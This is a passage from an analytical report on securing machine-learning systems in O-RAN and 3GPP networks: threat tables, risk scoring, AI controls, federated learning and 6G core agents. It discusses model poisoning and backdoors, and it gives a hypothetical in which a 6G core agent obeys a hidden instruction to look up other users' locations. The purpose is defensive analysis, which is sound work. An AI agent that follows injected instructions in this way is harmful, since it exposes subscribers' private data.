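| IM-1, IM-2, IM-3 | Control of training data; altered input in use; false labels | Training data, model, results, system behaviour | Low | Medium |
| IM-4 | Queries that reveal predictions or confidential data | Model, results, system behaviour | Low | Medium |
| DP-01 | Poisoning without knowledge of the algorithm | Database, training data, model, applications, controllers | Medium | High |
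| DP-02, DP-03 | Poisoning with partial or full knowledge | As for DP-01, plus the interfaces that carry data and policies | Medium | High |
| MEI-01 to MEI-03 | Membership inference, by knowledge, technique and target | Model, controllers | Medium | High |
| ME-01 to ME-03 | Model theft that costs the developer its advantage, leaks personal data or helps later attacks | Database, training data, model, controllers | Low | Medium |
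| MOI-01 | Reconstruction of training data through queries | Database, training data, model, results, system behaviour | Medium | High |
| MOI-02 | Reconstruction of training data with access to the model | As for MOI-01 | Low | Medium |
| SC-01 | Poisoning through the supply chain | Database, training data, model, applications, controllers | Medium | High |
| SC-02, SC-03, SC-05, SC-06 | Tampered model; backdoor; insecure maintenance interfaces; flawed libraries | As for SC-01 | Low | Medium |
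| SC-04 | Tampered hardware | Database, model, applications, controllers | Low | Medium |
| OI-01, OI-02 | Altered output that disrupts service, or that treats some subscribers unfairly | Training data, model, results, policies, base station data, controllers; for OI-02 also management data | Medium | High |
| MP-01 | Altered parameters | Model, applications, results | Medium | High |
| MP-02 | Altered inference code | Model, results | Medium | High |
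| MP-03 | Altered learning code | Applications | Medium | High |
| MP-04 | Hidden trigger, or malicious updates to a model that several parties train | Model, applications, results, system behaviour | Low | Medium |
| MS-01, MS-02 | Skewing through training data or feedback | Model, results, machine-learning system | Medium | High |
| TL-01 | Poisoning that passes from one model to another built on it | Database, training data, model, applications, controllers | Medium | High |
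| TL-02, TL-04 | Theft of the original model; a backdoor that passes to the new one | As for TL-01 | Low | Medium |
| TL-03 | Inputs that fool both models | Database, training data, model, controllers | Low | Medium |
| EL-01, EL-03 | Learning a model's structure from its energy use and delay; inputs that overload it | Database, model, controllers, accelerator software and firmware | Low | Medium |
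| EL-02 | Learning about input data from energy use and delay | Database, controllers, accelerator software and firmware | Low | Medium |
| EV-01 | Altered input in use, with partial knowledge | Database, training data, model, controllers | Medium | High |

The number 37 overstates how many different attacks there are. IM-1, IM-2, IM-4 and MP-04 closely match attacker capabilities in NIST's taxonomy, and a capability is usually part of several attacks. Someone who controls training data (IM-1) can poison a model, which DP-01 covers again. Evasion appears as both IM-2 and EV-01, with different ratings. The *Open RAN Security Report* has an appendix on duplicates in the alliance's threat analysis and lists AI poisoning among the open challenges.

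Duplicate threat entries can lead a team to different safeguards. WG11 maps each of the 37 threats to some of its 17 general security principles. It selects ten for DP-01, including secure boot and secure updates but not secure storage, while for IM-1 it selects secure storage but neither secure boot nor secure updates. A team that looks up only one entry could leave either the stored training data or the software update process unprotected.

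Searching for "T-AIML" also misses some relevant threats. WG11 lists several under the management system, such as T-SMO-11, where an insider poisons stored training data or models, and T-SMO-31, where the poisoned data comes from an outside source.

### The severity and likelihood scales

The O-RAN ALLIANCE rates severity by these factors:

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal data unlikely to reveal a subscriber's identity | Personal data that can identify a subscriber | Sensitive personal data, such as health or religion |
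| Confidentiality | Internal information | Login credentials or configuration data | Trade secrets or master keys |
| Integrity | Minor or unnoticeable effect | Some functions or outputs change | Normal functioning changes completely |
| Availability | Interruption of seconds to hours | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| Units affected | One distributed unit and its radio unit | One distributed unit and several radio units | Several of both |
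| Existing O-RAN requirements | Protect against insiders and outsiders | Protect only against outsiders | None |

The factor for units applies only to threats to those units and the link between them. WG11 uses another factor for attacks on clock synchronisation.

Likelihood has its own factors:

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing O-RAN requirements | Protect against insiders and outsiders | Protect only against outsiders | None |
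| Start of the attack | Needs administrator or similar rights | Needs direct access to the system | Possible from the internet or an untrusted network |
| Exposure | Few interfaces | A medium number | Many |
| Zero trust | Outer defences are enough | Damaging attacks | Reconnaissance |
| Open-source and bought-in software | Well supported and widely used | Late patches or moderate support | No regular patches or broad support |

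Zero trust is the principle that nobody gets access just because they are inside the network, since an attacker may already be there. WG11 rates reconnaissance as more likely than damage because an intruder who breaks something is easier to detect.

Low, Medium and High count as 1, 2 and 3, and the calculation is:

Risk = severity × likelihood

A result of 1 or 2 is Low risk, 3 or 4 is Medium, and 6 or 9 is High. This method is coarser than Habler and colleagues' risk tool, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

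It is harder to check how WG11 derives a likelihood from the factors. WG11 gives two general threats, T-O-RAN-03 and T-O-RAN-06, the same factor ratings, with High for the start of the attack and Medium for existing requirements. Yet it rates the likelihood of T-O-RAN-03 as Medium and that of T-O-RAN-06 as High. WG11 notes that T-O-RAN-03 takes an attacker several steps, which may explain the difference, but the number of steps is not a factor on the scale.

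The factor for existing requirements also appears on both scales, so a missing requirement can raise the risk twice. The rating can fall once WG11 publishes a requirement, even if an operator hasn't implemented it. For some threats, WG11 states that the rating depends on implementation. For example, it rates interception on the management link to the radio unit as unlikely provided that operators encrypt the link.

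### A poisoning threat, step by step

In DP-01, the attacker controls a source of training data and knows the model's inputs and outputs, but not its algorithm. The source could be, for example, the load reports from which an rApp learns when to switch off cells.

1. The affected assets include the database, the training data and the model.
2. WG11 rates the severity as High, because poisoning causes a major change in how the model functions. That gives 3.
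3. It rates the likelihood as Medium, because the attack "needs sophistication to execute". That gives 2.
4. The risk is 3 × 2 = 6, which is High.

Changing only the assumption about the attacker's skill gives these results:

| Skill the attack needs | Likelihood | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sophistication | Low (1) | 3 | Medium |
| Some sophistication | Medium (2) | 6 | High |
| Almost none, because a ready-made tool exists | High (3) | 9 | High |

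WG11 has in effect published the first two rows. IM-1 describes almost the same attack, but WG11 assumes it needs "high sophistication", so it rates the risk as only Medium. Because all 37 threats have the same severity and none has a High likelihood, WG11's judgement of how much skill an attack needs determines the risk rating of nearly every threat.

The likelihood table has no row for skill. WG11 says that the factor for the start of an attack takes the attacker's capabilities into account, but the three levels describe only access. Under these levels, DP-01 would have a High likelihood if the false load came from subscribers' phones and a Low one if the attacker needed an administrator's account. An operator should therefore score each route separately and record access and skill as separate assumptions.

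WG11 also departs from its own zero-trust rule, which sets Medium as the minimum likelihood, by rating 20 of the 37 machine-learning threats as Low. If it applied the rule, the scores of all 20 would rise from 3 to 6, and every threat would be a High risk. The ratings would then be consistent with the rule, but they wouldn't help an operator decide what to fix first.

Some of the reasons WG11 gives for its ratings don't fit a telecom network or the threat in question. The impact description for TL-03 mentions self-driving cars and healthcare. For MOI-02, where an attacker reconstructs training data, WG11 justifies the confidentiality rating by citing a major change in the model's functioning, which is an effect on integrity. This suggests WG11 copied some ratings between entries without considering each one separately.

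An operator can improve on the severity ratings, and WG11 recommends a separate analysis for each use and deployment. If a fixed rule prevents the rApp from switching off a cell unless a neighbour has spare capacity, poisoning might alter only some of the system's behaviour. The severity would then be Medium, and DP-01 would score 2 × 2 = 4, a Medium risk.

### Why a likelihood rating goes out of date

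A likelihood rating based on attackers' skill goes out of date as attacks become easier to carry out. The malicious xApp that Gajjar and colleagues tested took expertise to build, but someone with a copy of such code would need much less. An AI model that can carry out the steps of an intrusion reduces the skill required further. It also weakens the reasoning behind T-O-RAN-03, because a long sequence of steps is less of an obstacle when software carries it out.

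The O-RAN ALLIANCE announced in February 2026 that it would update its original risk analysis that year because, it said, its specifications had improved O-RAN's security. That is a good reason to lower some ratings, but an update should also consider whether attacks have become easier. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), version 9 of the threat report takes existing requirements into account to show the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place.

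An operator can make it easier to see when a threat rating is out of date by recording what would change it. For DP-01, "likelihood Medium until someone publishes working attack code for this type of rApp" is more useful than "likelihood Medium", because the team then knows when to score the threat again.

### The AI controls

In the same February announcement, the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed the AI controls from version 14 of its requirements specification. The list includes only their names, so the descriptions in this table are based on the terms' usual meanings. The last column has suggested checks for testers.

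| Control | What it does | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model integrity and confidentiality; authentication and authorisation for models and AI | Stops people from altering, copying or using a model without permission | Whether the product rejects an altered model and an unauthorised query |
| Secure data sourcing, sanitisation and transformation | Limits where data comes from and cleans it before use | Whether data from an unknown source or outside the valid range gets through |
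| Data poisoning prevention | Keeps harmful samples from affecting training | The effect of selected poisoning attacks |
| Adversarial training | Includes manipulated examples in training | Training records, and accuracy under selected attacks |
| Differential privacy | Limits how much the model depends on any one record | The training procedure and its privacy limit |
| Model splitting | Divides a model between several places, so a thief in one gets only part of it | What an intruder in each place could copy |
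| Feature selection training | Chooses which inputs the model uses, for example leaving out those that outsiders can easily alter | The list of inputs and the reasons for it |
| Model distillation | Trains a second model on the outputs of the first | Training records, and accuracy under selected attacks |
| Model agility via retraining | Lets the operator replace a damaged model quickly | The time from an alarm to a working replacement |
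| Model ensemble methods | Combines the answers of several models | Whether one compromised model can change the decision |
| Explainable models | Shows which inputs led to a decision | Whether changing those inputs changes the decision |
| Energy and latency obfuscation | Hides patterns in power use and running time | Whether measurements still reveal the model's structure |
| Robust AI/ML models | Keeps a model reliable when its input changes | Nothing specific, until someone defines the change |

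WG11 lists all of these under the heading "Mandatory Requirements" and marks none of the AI controls as optional. It does mark several uses of MACsec, an encryption protocol for Ethernet links, as optional in its table of interface security.

The heading doesn't show how strict each AI requirement is. A specification might require a product to support a control, to use it at all times, or to use it only where a certain threat exists. A buyer should check the clause itself for "shall" or "should" and for any conditions. The verb can also change between versions. In July 2026, WG11 changed support for one type of login key from "shall" to "should" in its protocols specification.

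Models probably don't all have to use every control, because some controls work against each other. Hiding a model's running time usually means adding delay, and a near-real-time RIC can tolerate little of it. Frequent retraining replaces damaged models quickly, but it also gives an attacker more chances to poison them.

There is less evidence of tests for AI controls than of requirements for them. The O-RAN ALLIANCE released version 13 of its test specification in July 2026. Its summary of the changes covers encryption, certificates, malformed messages, access to the radio unit and logging, but no AI controls. The summary covers only what is new, so earlier versions may contain AI tests. The alliance's first security certificate for products is for the radio unit, so it doesn't cover the controllers where xApps and rApps run.

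### Differential privacy needs a number

Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality left a team to decide how much one training record may affect a model. Differential privacy turns that decision into a number, written ε (epsilon). Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure satisfies differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible models:

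Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without the record. With ε = 0.1, one record can make a given result at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. A vendor could truthfully claim differential privacy in both cases, so requiring it without setting a maximum ε ensures very little privacy.

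The requirement also has to define a "record". If a record is one signal measurement, a subscriber whose phone contributed 200 measurements has much weaker protection, because the limits add up. With ε = 0.1 per measurement, the guarantee for all 200 is only ε = 20. An operator that wants to protect subscribers should define a record as everything one subscriber contributed.

To confirm ε, a tester needs to examine the training procedure and how much randomness it adds, which the vendor may regard as a trade secret. Querying the finished model might expose a violation but can't rule one out, because untried queries might still expose one.

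### Whether "robust models" can be tested

Signature checking is easy to test by submitting an application with an invalid signature and seeing whether the management system rejects it. The control "Robust AI/ML models" has no such test, because it doesn't specify what the model should withstand. The interference xApp that Gajjar and colleagues attacked would pass a test that made weak changes to its input and fail one that made strong changes.

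An operator can turn the phrase into a testable requirement by adding the missing conditions. For the switch-off rApp, it might read:

"When up to 5% of load reports are false by up to 30%, the rApp shall switch off a busy cell in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions. The vendor shall show this with 95% confidence on the operator's own data, and again after each retraining."

The requirement determines the number of tests. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001, this drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995, so the vendor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Load readings taken 15 minutes apart in the same cell are not independent, so 3,000 consecutive readings would be weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

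Even a sound result covers only the kinds of false report in the test. An attacker looks for the few reports that work rather than choosing at random, and a rare failure is enough if the attacker can repeat it. The test plan should therefore include a team that searches for failures with a stated level of access and a fixed amount of time. A pass then means that this team found no successful attack within those limits. This is a narrower claim than "robust", but another team can check it.

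An assessor could instead check whether the vendor carried out adversarial training. This takes less work and gives a clear answer, but it doesn't show whether the model is robust, because a vendor could train against weak attacks, keep perfect records and still deliver a fragile model.

### ETSI's editions and the alliance's current versions

ETSI also publishes the alliance's security documents, but its editions can be well behind the alliance's own. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), published in June, contains version 3. The alliance had replaced that version in July 2024 and was on version 5 when ETSI published version 3. Version 8 came out eight months after the ETSI edition, and version 9 five months later.

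A team that uses ETSI's edition as its AI threat list would start with about one page on threats to machine-learning systems, whereas version 5 has about nine. The ETSI edition's cover is also confusing, because the document is numbered as a technical report but labelled "TECHNICAL SPECIFICATION" below the title.

The requirements specification has the same problem. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) contains version 9.01, while the alliance's versions 14 and 15 date from February and July 2026. A contract that cites ETSI's June 2025 edition doesn't oblige the vendor to meet controls the alliance added later. Buyers who want the newer AI controls should cite the alliance's document by version number and agree with the vendor on what happens when the next version appears.

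### Responsibility among several vendors

A requirement is of little use if each company assumes another is meeting it. In a conventional RAN, one vendor supplies most of the system, so the operator knows which company to contact about a problem. In an open RAN, a poisoned model might involve a base station vendor that supplied the measurements, another company that runs the controller, a developer that trained the rApp, and the operator that stored the data.

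A study from Virginia Tech, *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability*, argues that unclear responsibility creates security risks of its own. Vendors may assess their products with different testing frameworks, and weaknesses can fall into the gaps between them. The study examines threats from MITRE's FiGHT and WG11's report that are most affected by this, and proposes a RASCI chart for assigning the work. The letters stand for these roles:

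- Responsible: does the work
- Accountable: answers for the result
- Supports: helps to do the work
- Consulted: gives advice
- Informed: learns of the result

The study offers its chart as a starting point for negotiations among the companies involved. As an illustration, a chart for DP-01 and the switch-off rApp might look like this:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Supports | Consulted | Informed |
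|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check load reports before training | Operator's data team | Operator | Base station vendor | rApp developer | Controller vendor |
| Test each retrained model with false reports | rApp developer | rApp developer | Operator's data team | Base station vendor | Controller vendor |
| Enforce the limits on switching off cells | Controller vendor | Operator | rApp developer | Base station vendor | Operations staff |
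| Restore an earlier model after an attack | Operations staff | Operator | rApp developer | Controller vendor | Base station vendor |

The chart shows two practical problems. The rApp developer can't test a retrained model properly without the operator's data, which may reveal subscribers' movements. The operator can't restore an earlier model if the developer's licence or software allows only the latest one. Both are much easier to solve before the operator signs the contract than during an attack.

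The chart doesn't give anyone the power to carry out a task. An operator accountable for checking load reports can't do it well if the base station vendor won't disclose how its counters work. The contract needs to give each party the access its role requires and name who can switch off the rApp while the companies argue about the cause of a problem.

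## Machine-learning security in 3GPP and ITU-T work

Some of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's AI controls secure the exchange of data and models by limiting who receives them and protecting against alteration in transit. Others, such as adversarial training, address whether a model's outputs are sound. SA3, the 3GPP security group, works almost entirely on securing exchanges.

An interface standard covers what vendors must agree on for their products to work together. If one vendor's NWDAF sends a model to another vendor's, both companies have to agree on the messages, the proof of identity and the encryption of the link, but not on how either trains its models. 3GPP also has a security test specification (a SCAS) for the NWDAF. An outside tester can check an exchange by sending a request without valid credentials and seeing whether the function refuses it, but no comparable message would reveal a poisoned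 model.

However, the limit is partly a choice, because 3GPP could define a field for a model's test results or the origin of its training data and still leave the model's design to the vendor. The security procedures described below don't use such a field.

### Who may request data

3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026) is the security specification for the 5G system. Its Annex X covers network analytics and is normative, so it can contain requirements. The annex relies on the Network Repository Function (NRF), which keeps a directory of the core's functions. Before using a service, a function gets an access token from the NRF, and the function that provides the service checks the token. TLS protects the messages unless the operator secures its network in another way.

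Tokens are less simple when there is an intermediary. An NWDAF can collect data through a Data Collection Coordination Function (DCCF), which can pass the same data to several consumers. A function that saw only the DCCF's request couldn't tell whether the NWDAF behind it had a right to the data. Annex X deals with this in four steps:

1. The NWDAF sends the DCCF its request, a token, and a separate credential that proves the NWDAF's identity.
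2. The DCCF forwards the credential to the NRF and requests a second token.
3. The NRF checks that the NWDAF may have the data and that the DCCF may request it on the NWDAF's behalf. The new token names both.
4. The function that holds the data checks that the credential and the token name the same NWDAF, then releases the data.

An NRF from Release 16 or earlier checks only the DCCF and leaves the NWDAF's name out of the token, so the DCCF itself has to authorise the NWDAF. An operator with a new NWDAF but an old NRF therefore has a weaker control than Annex X suggests, and its threat model should record the release of each function.

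Operators also exchange analytics about roaming subscribers. The NWDAF that receives a foreign operator's request checks it against a list of the analytics that operator may have, and applies the home operator's policy on hiding or anonymising details. The implementer chooses how to anonymise them. 3GPP's preparatory *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (TR 33.738, 2023) describes in detail one proposed solution, secure multi-party computation, which lets several networks calculate a joint result without showing each other their raw data. The roaming procedure in Annex X doesn't include it.

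### Sharing and storing a model

A vendor may want to share a trained model with some competitors but not others. Under Annex X, the NWDAF that trains the model registers a list of permitted vendors for each type of analytics. An NWDAF that requests the model registers its own vendor's identity. The NRF issues a token only if that vendor is on the list.

The procedure also restricts onward sharing. Suppose vendor A permits B and C to use its model for detecting hijacked phones. B's training function requests the model, but B has registered C and D as permitted vendors for the same analytics. The NRF rejects the request because D is not on A's list. Without this check, D could get A's model through B even though A had not permitted it.

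3GPP notes that the function supplying the model can't verify the receiving function's vendor identity and must rely on the NRF for it. An intruder who can edit the NRF's directory could therefore make a function appear to come from a permitted vendor. The right to change those entries belongs in the threat model as an asset, although it has nothing to do with machine learning.

The training function can also store a model in the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF). In the study, 3GPP warned that operators can't fully trust the ADRF with other companies' models, and that the usual tokens don't show whether a function may retrieve a particular model. To address this, Annex X specifies a list of the functions permitted to retrieve each stored model. If the list is missing, only the function that stored the model can retrieve it.

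Annex X is less clear about whether the stored model must be encrypted. It says the model "is stored in encrypted format" unless the training function and the repository are in the same system, from the same vendor and in the same operator security domain. Under 3GPP's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement and "is" does not. A vendor could therefore argue that the sentence only describes the procedure, and a buyer could reply that the annex is normative. Writing "shall encrypt" into the contract is easier than resolving that dispute later.

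The vendor also chooses the encryption method. 3GPP doesn't specify how the receiver downloads the file or gets the key, so four vendors that all exchange models might need six separate agreements about keys, one for each pair. The procedure also has no step for signing the model, so a vendor that wants its signature to stay with the file has to add that step.

### Joint training

In federated training, several NWDAFs train the same model on their own data and send a server only the resulting parameters. The server combines them, often by taking a weighted average:

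*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the parameters from client *k*, *n*ₖ is its number of training examples, and *N* is the total number of examples. The raw data stays with the clients.

Annex X specifies who may take part. Each client registers the vendors whose servers it will work with for a given type of analytics, and the NRF issues the server a token only if its vendor is among them. 3GPP's study had listed two potential requirements, that a server be authorised to include a client and that a client be authorised to join. The specification treats the second as implied by the first, with no separate authorisation for the client, because a client can join only if the server selects it.

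These checks address a threat from the study, in which an unauthorised client harms the joint model, but an authorised client can do the same harm. If ten clients have equal amounts of data, each has a weight of 0.1, so a client can raise one parameter of the joint model by 2 by adding 20 to its own value. The server can identify the client that sent the update, but it still includes the update in the average.

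Annex X sets no limit on how far one client may move the model. The server's vendor could use the median of the ten values, which a single extreme value barely affects. However, an honest NWDAF that serves a stadium may also send unusual values, and the joint model would then learn little about stadiums.

The study also mentions the privacy threat that an unauthorised group could use a client's local model to infer details of its training data. Authorisation prevents outsiders from obtaining the local model, but the legitimate server still receives it. An operator that considers the server's vendor a possible attacker also needs protection built into training, such as differential privacy with a stated ε.

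Release 19 adds vertical federated learning, in which the participants hold different information about the same subscribers. An operator might have signal measurements, for example, while a video company knows how often playback stalled. The November 2024 draft of the preparatory study, 3GPP's *TR 33.784* (2024), proposes solutions for authorising this with either the NWDAF or an outside application as the server, and Annex X now covers both cases. Outside applications have to go through the Network Exposure Function (NEF), the core's gateway for external companies. The internal identifiers of core functions "shall not" leave the operator's domain through it, and the NEF "can" be responsible for replacing subscribers' internal identities with external ones. An outside application acting as the client decides by its own local policy whether to accept a request.

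### User consent

Subscribers' consent matters mainly when the NWDAF uses their data. Annex V of TS 33.501 sets general rules for consent, but they apply only if regional law or the operator's policy requires it. The core's subscriber database stores each decision with the subscriber's identity and the purpose of the processing. The function that enforces consent, often the NWDAF, must refuse any request the subscriber hasn't consented to. If it can't determine the purpose of the processing, it must ask for the purpose or refuse the request.

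Consent lasts until someone revokes it. It is tied to the subscription, which is a weakness when the subscriber and the user are different. For example, a company may have given consent for an employee's phone, and 3GPP leaves the company and the employee to settle the matter between themselves.

After a subscriber revokes consent, functions have to stop collecting and processing the data. They may delete it, quarantine it or keep it for a while, depending on local policy and law. Annex V doesn't address models that have already learned from the data. An operator could delete every record of a subscriber's movements but keep using a forecaster trained on them, and a privacy attack on that forecaster might still reveal something about the subscriber. To prevent this, the operator would have to retrain the model without those records, or limit each subscriber's influence on it from the start.

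In 3GPP positioning, a Location Management Function can use a machine-learning model to work out where a phone is. 3GPP requires the subscriber's consent for training this model and monitoring its performance where law or policy calls for it. Locating a phone with the trained model depends only on the subscriber's ordinary privacy settings for location services. A subscriber who refuses consent can therefore stay out of the training data and still have their phone located by the model.

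### From study to specification

TR 33.738 examined six issues. Comparing them with Annex X shows where SA3's work on automation stopped:

| Issue in the study | In Annex X | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging data and analytics when roaming | Yes | How to anonymise or restrict them |
| Choosing members for federated training | Yes | Finer checks by each client |
| Storing and sharing models | Yes | Encryption, delivery of keys, downloading |
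| Detecting core functions that behave abnormally | No clause of its own | The detection method |
| Detecting applications with the NWDAF's help | No clause of its own | – |
| Detecting cyberattacks | No clause of its own | – |

The three issues with their own clause all concern exchanges. The fourth issue is the most interesting of the others because 3GPP recognises there that authentication has limits. A core function can authenticate correctly and then misbehave because of a configuration error or corrupted data. 3GPP concludes that the function can then no longer be assumed trustworthy, even if it passed every earlier check. The same reasoning applies to a model. For core functions, the study proposes only that the network should be able to collect the data needed to detect the problem, and it places the choice of detection algorithm outside 3GPP's scope.

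Release 18 also included two studies of areas outside the NWDAF. TR 33.877 covers machine learning in the RAN, and TR 33.898 covers AI services and applications that run over the 5G network. Both are technical reports, so they are not binding on vendors.

ETSI gives some reasons for confidence about privacy in the RAN. Data about phones carries temporary identifiers, and the information that phones and base stations generate stays inside the 3GPP network and isn't exposed to third parties. That holds for a conventional network, but in an open RAN a third party's xApp may process those measurements, so an operator can't automatically assume the same. Temporary identifiers also don't protect against poisoning, because a false measurement does the same damage whichever identifier it carries.

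### Three ways to send a model to a phone

Some models have to run on the phone. *AI/ML security privacy implications* (2025), an expired individual draft at the IETF, covers uses of machine learning on the radio link, including positioning, directing radio beams, and compact feedback about the state of the channel. For channel feedback, the phone may need part of the model itself. ETSI's diagrams of three routes for delivering a model to the phone (control plane, user plane and hybrid) show who would hold the keys in each case.

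On the control plane, an application function sends the model to the operator's core over an existing secure connection. The core derives a key from the ones that protect the phone's signalling and uses it to protect the model all the way to the phone. The phone verifies the model and reports success. The operator has full control, so the model's owner has to trust the operator with the model. This method can also use a lot of capacity, since sending a 20-megabyte model to 50,000 phones would put a terabyte on channels designed for short messages.

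On the user plane, the owner can encrypt the model end to end, and the operator only carries it. ETSI notes that this approach doesn't fully support cases where one company owns a model and another manages it.

For the hybrid route, ETSI names AKMA as one method for setting up the keys. AKMA derives keys for an application from the phone's normal login to the network. The home operator, the operator currently serving the phone, and the model's owner or custodian share control of the keys.

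| Route | Who controls the keys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | The operator | Large models compete with signalling |
| User plane | The model's owner, if it encrypts end to end | The operator can't control the model but gets the complaints |
| Hybrid | Both operators and the model's owner or custodian | All of them have to support the same key arrangement |

The hybrid seems best for a large model that affects the network, because the operator can refuse the keys. ETSI's diagrams also provide for limits on the environment or context in which the phone may use a model. An operator could apply such limits to a handover model trained for only one city. ETSI's report contains no requirements, so none of the three routes is mandatory. In all three, the phone checks only how the file is protected, so a handover model that drops calls would pass.

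### The 6G security study

SA3 is studying 6G security in TR 33.801-01. The February 2026 draft, 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), is version 0.3.0, and its cover is marked not for implementation. It lists seven security areas, from the overall architecture to data collection for security monitoring, and AI is not one of them. Most of the text is still headings and placeholders, even for undisputed areas, so the omission means less than it would in a finished report.

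Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon and Lenovo had already asked for an AI security area in *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025), a contribution to a 3GPP meeting in October 2025. They argued that 5G may not be adequate for a network that acts on users' stated intentions. Somebody objected that "AI agent" had no definition. The reply, in another contribution to the same meeting, was that SA3 would follow the architecture group, SA2. But SA2 had only a provisional note, which describes agents as "autonomously performing tasks on behalf of users, systems, and/or applications" and leaves the definition to further study. The difficulty with definitions extends across 3GPP, whose draft overview of AI work, *TR 22.850* (2025), has separate terminology sections for three working groups.

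By February 2026, support was much broader. Fourteen organisations, including Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, China Mobile and the Dutch operator KPN, submitted *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026) to 3GPP. It proposes an area for the security and privacy of any AI mechanisms that the 6G architecture studies define, but doesn't yet name any threats or requirements. It would also make SA3's progress depend on those studies. That makes sense for securing exchanges, because SA3 can't protect an interface before it is defined, but less sense for poisoning and evasion, which SA3 could examine without knowing the final interfaces.

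Version 0.3.0 doesn't contain the proposed area but has an empty template for additional areas. In April 2026, Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* still listed AI security among the topics for 3GPP. An operator can reasonably expect the study to cover AI security in some form but can't yet cite a 6G requirement for it.

### Agents in the 6G core

SA2 is responsible for deciding where AI agents belong in the 6G core, and its members disagree. According to ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core*, two competing approaches went forward at SA2's meeting in May 2026. One would add agent-based functions to the core itself. Such a function would receive a request from a user or an application describing the result they want, then call existing core functions as tools to achieve it. The architecture was still under discussion in August, according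 to Omdia's *AI Native 6G System Architecture* (2026).

This design would make token-based security less effective. Suppose a gaming company asks for a fast connection for one tournament. The agent might call one function to reserve capacity, another to change traffic priorities and a third to look up where the players are. It would need authorisation for all three, and each would receive a valid token from a legitimate core function. If the company's request contained a hidden instruction to look up other people's locations and the agent followed it, the token check would not block the lookup.

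3GPP could partly address this with the DCCF procedure, by requiring the token to name both the agent and the party it acts for. A request on behalf of the gaming company would then never carry more rights than the company has, so the lookup would fail even if the instruction had completely misled the agent. A harmful action within the company's rights, such as reserving far more capacity than the tournament needs, would still succeed.

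An operator could also keep agents outside the core and make them go through the NEF like any other external application. The operator could then restrict and record their requests in one place. The agents would know less about the network and would probably react more slowly, which weakens the case for having them. This is a real argument for putting agents in the core, but its supporters need to show that faster reactions justify the wider access.

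### ITU-T Study Group 17

Study Group 17 is responsible for security in ITU-T, the standards sector of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The group's best-known standard, X.509, defines the digital certificates that core network functions use to identify themselves over TLS.

A Study Group 17 document on AI may be a work item, which is a draft the group can still change or abandon, or an approved Recommendation, which is a finished but voluntary standard. A tender that cites one should give its status and date as well as its title, because a vendor can't show compliance with a draft that may change.

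### A poisoned model with a valid signature

The NWDAF model that detects denial-of-service attacks is a good test of the division between exchange and behaviour. An attacker could use hacked cameras to send traffic that would train the model to treat a certain timing pattern as normal. The vendor, without noticing, would train the model on this data, sign it and store it in the ADRF. Another NWDAF would then retrieve the model using the procedure in Annex X.

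The signature depends only on the model file. The vendor calculates a short fingerprint (a hash) of the file and signs it with its private key. The receiver recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. The check succeeds even though the model is poisoned, because the poisoning happened before the vendor calculated and signed the fingerprint.

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
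|---|---|---|
| NRF compares the vendors | The receiver's vendor may have the model | Pass |
| Access tokens | The receiver may use the training function and the repository | Pass |
| The repository's own list | This particular function may retrieve this model | Pass |
| TLS | Nobody altered the messages on the way | Pass |
| The vendor's signature | This is the file that the vendor signed | Pass |
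| Replay of recorded attack traffic | The model detects those attacks | Fail, if the recording contains the rhythm |

Every check of the exchange returns the correct result, yet the operator still installs a detector that misses the attack. If the attacker had instead replaced a sound model in the repository, the signature check would have revealed the replacement immediately.

The division isn't strict, because controls on exchanges also prevent some poisoning. If every function has to authenticate itself, an intruder can't easily pose as a core function and feed false data to the DCCF. The cameras still get past this control because they belong to genuine customers.

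The signature is also useful after the attack succeeds. It shows that the fault arose before the vendor signed, so investigators can check the training data first and the repository later. It also identifies the faulty version, so the operator can find and withdraw every copy.

A signature can provide some evidence of how a model behaves if the operator requires testing before signing. The vendor tests the model, then signs the file together with the test record. The operator replays its own attack traffic against the model and adds a second signature, and the NWDAF accepts only models that have both. 3GPP's procedure allows this but does not require it.

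## How a secure development lifecycle changes for machine learning

In an ordinary secure development lifecycle, a vendor that adds a function to its base station software first writes down the security requirements and reviews the design against a threat model. Its developers follow secure coding rules, testers look for flaws, and the vendor signs and releases the software. It then issues patches as people find new flaws. The code around a machine-learning model requires the same steps, but the model itself requires additional ones.

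| Stage | Ordinary software | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Who may use the function, and what it must protect | Where training data may come from, and which mistakes are unacceptable |
| Design review | Threats to components and interfaces | Threats to training data, labels and feedback |
| Coding | Coding rules and code review | A record of which data and settings produced which model |
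| Testing | Tests that pass or fail | Error rates with a margin of uncertainty, and simulated attacks on the model |
| Release | A signed software package | A signed model with records of its data and tests |
| Patching | Corrected code | Retraining, a return to an earlier model, or a control outside the model |

### Why the ordinary lifecycle is not enough

The case for these additions rests on four differences between a model and ordinary code.

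Data shapes a model's behaviour, so a detector may have learned from an attacker's disguised traffic even if a reviewer finds no flaw in its training code.

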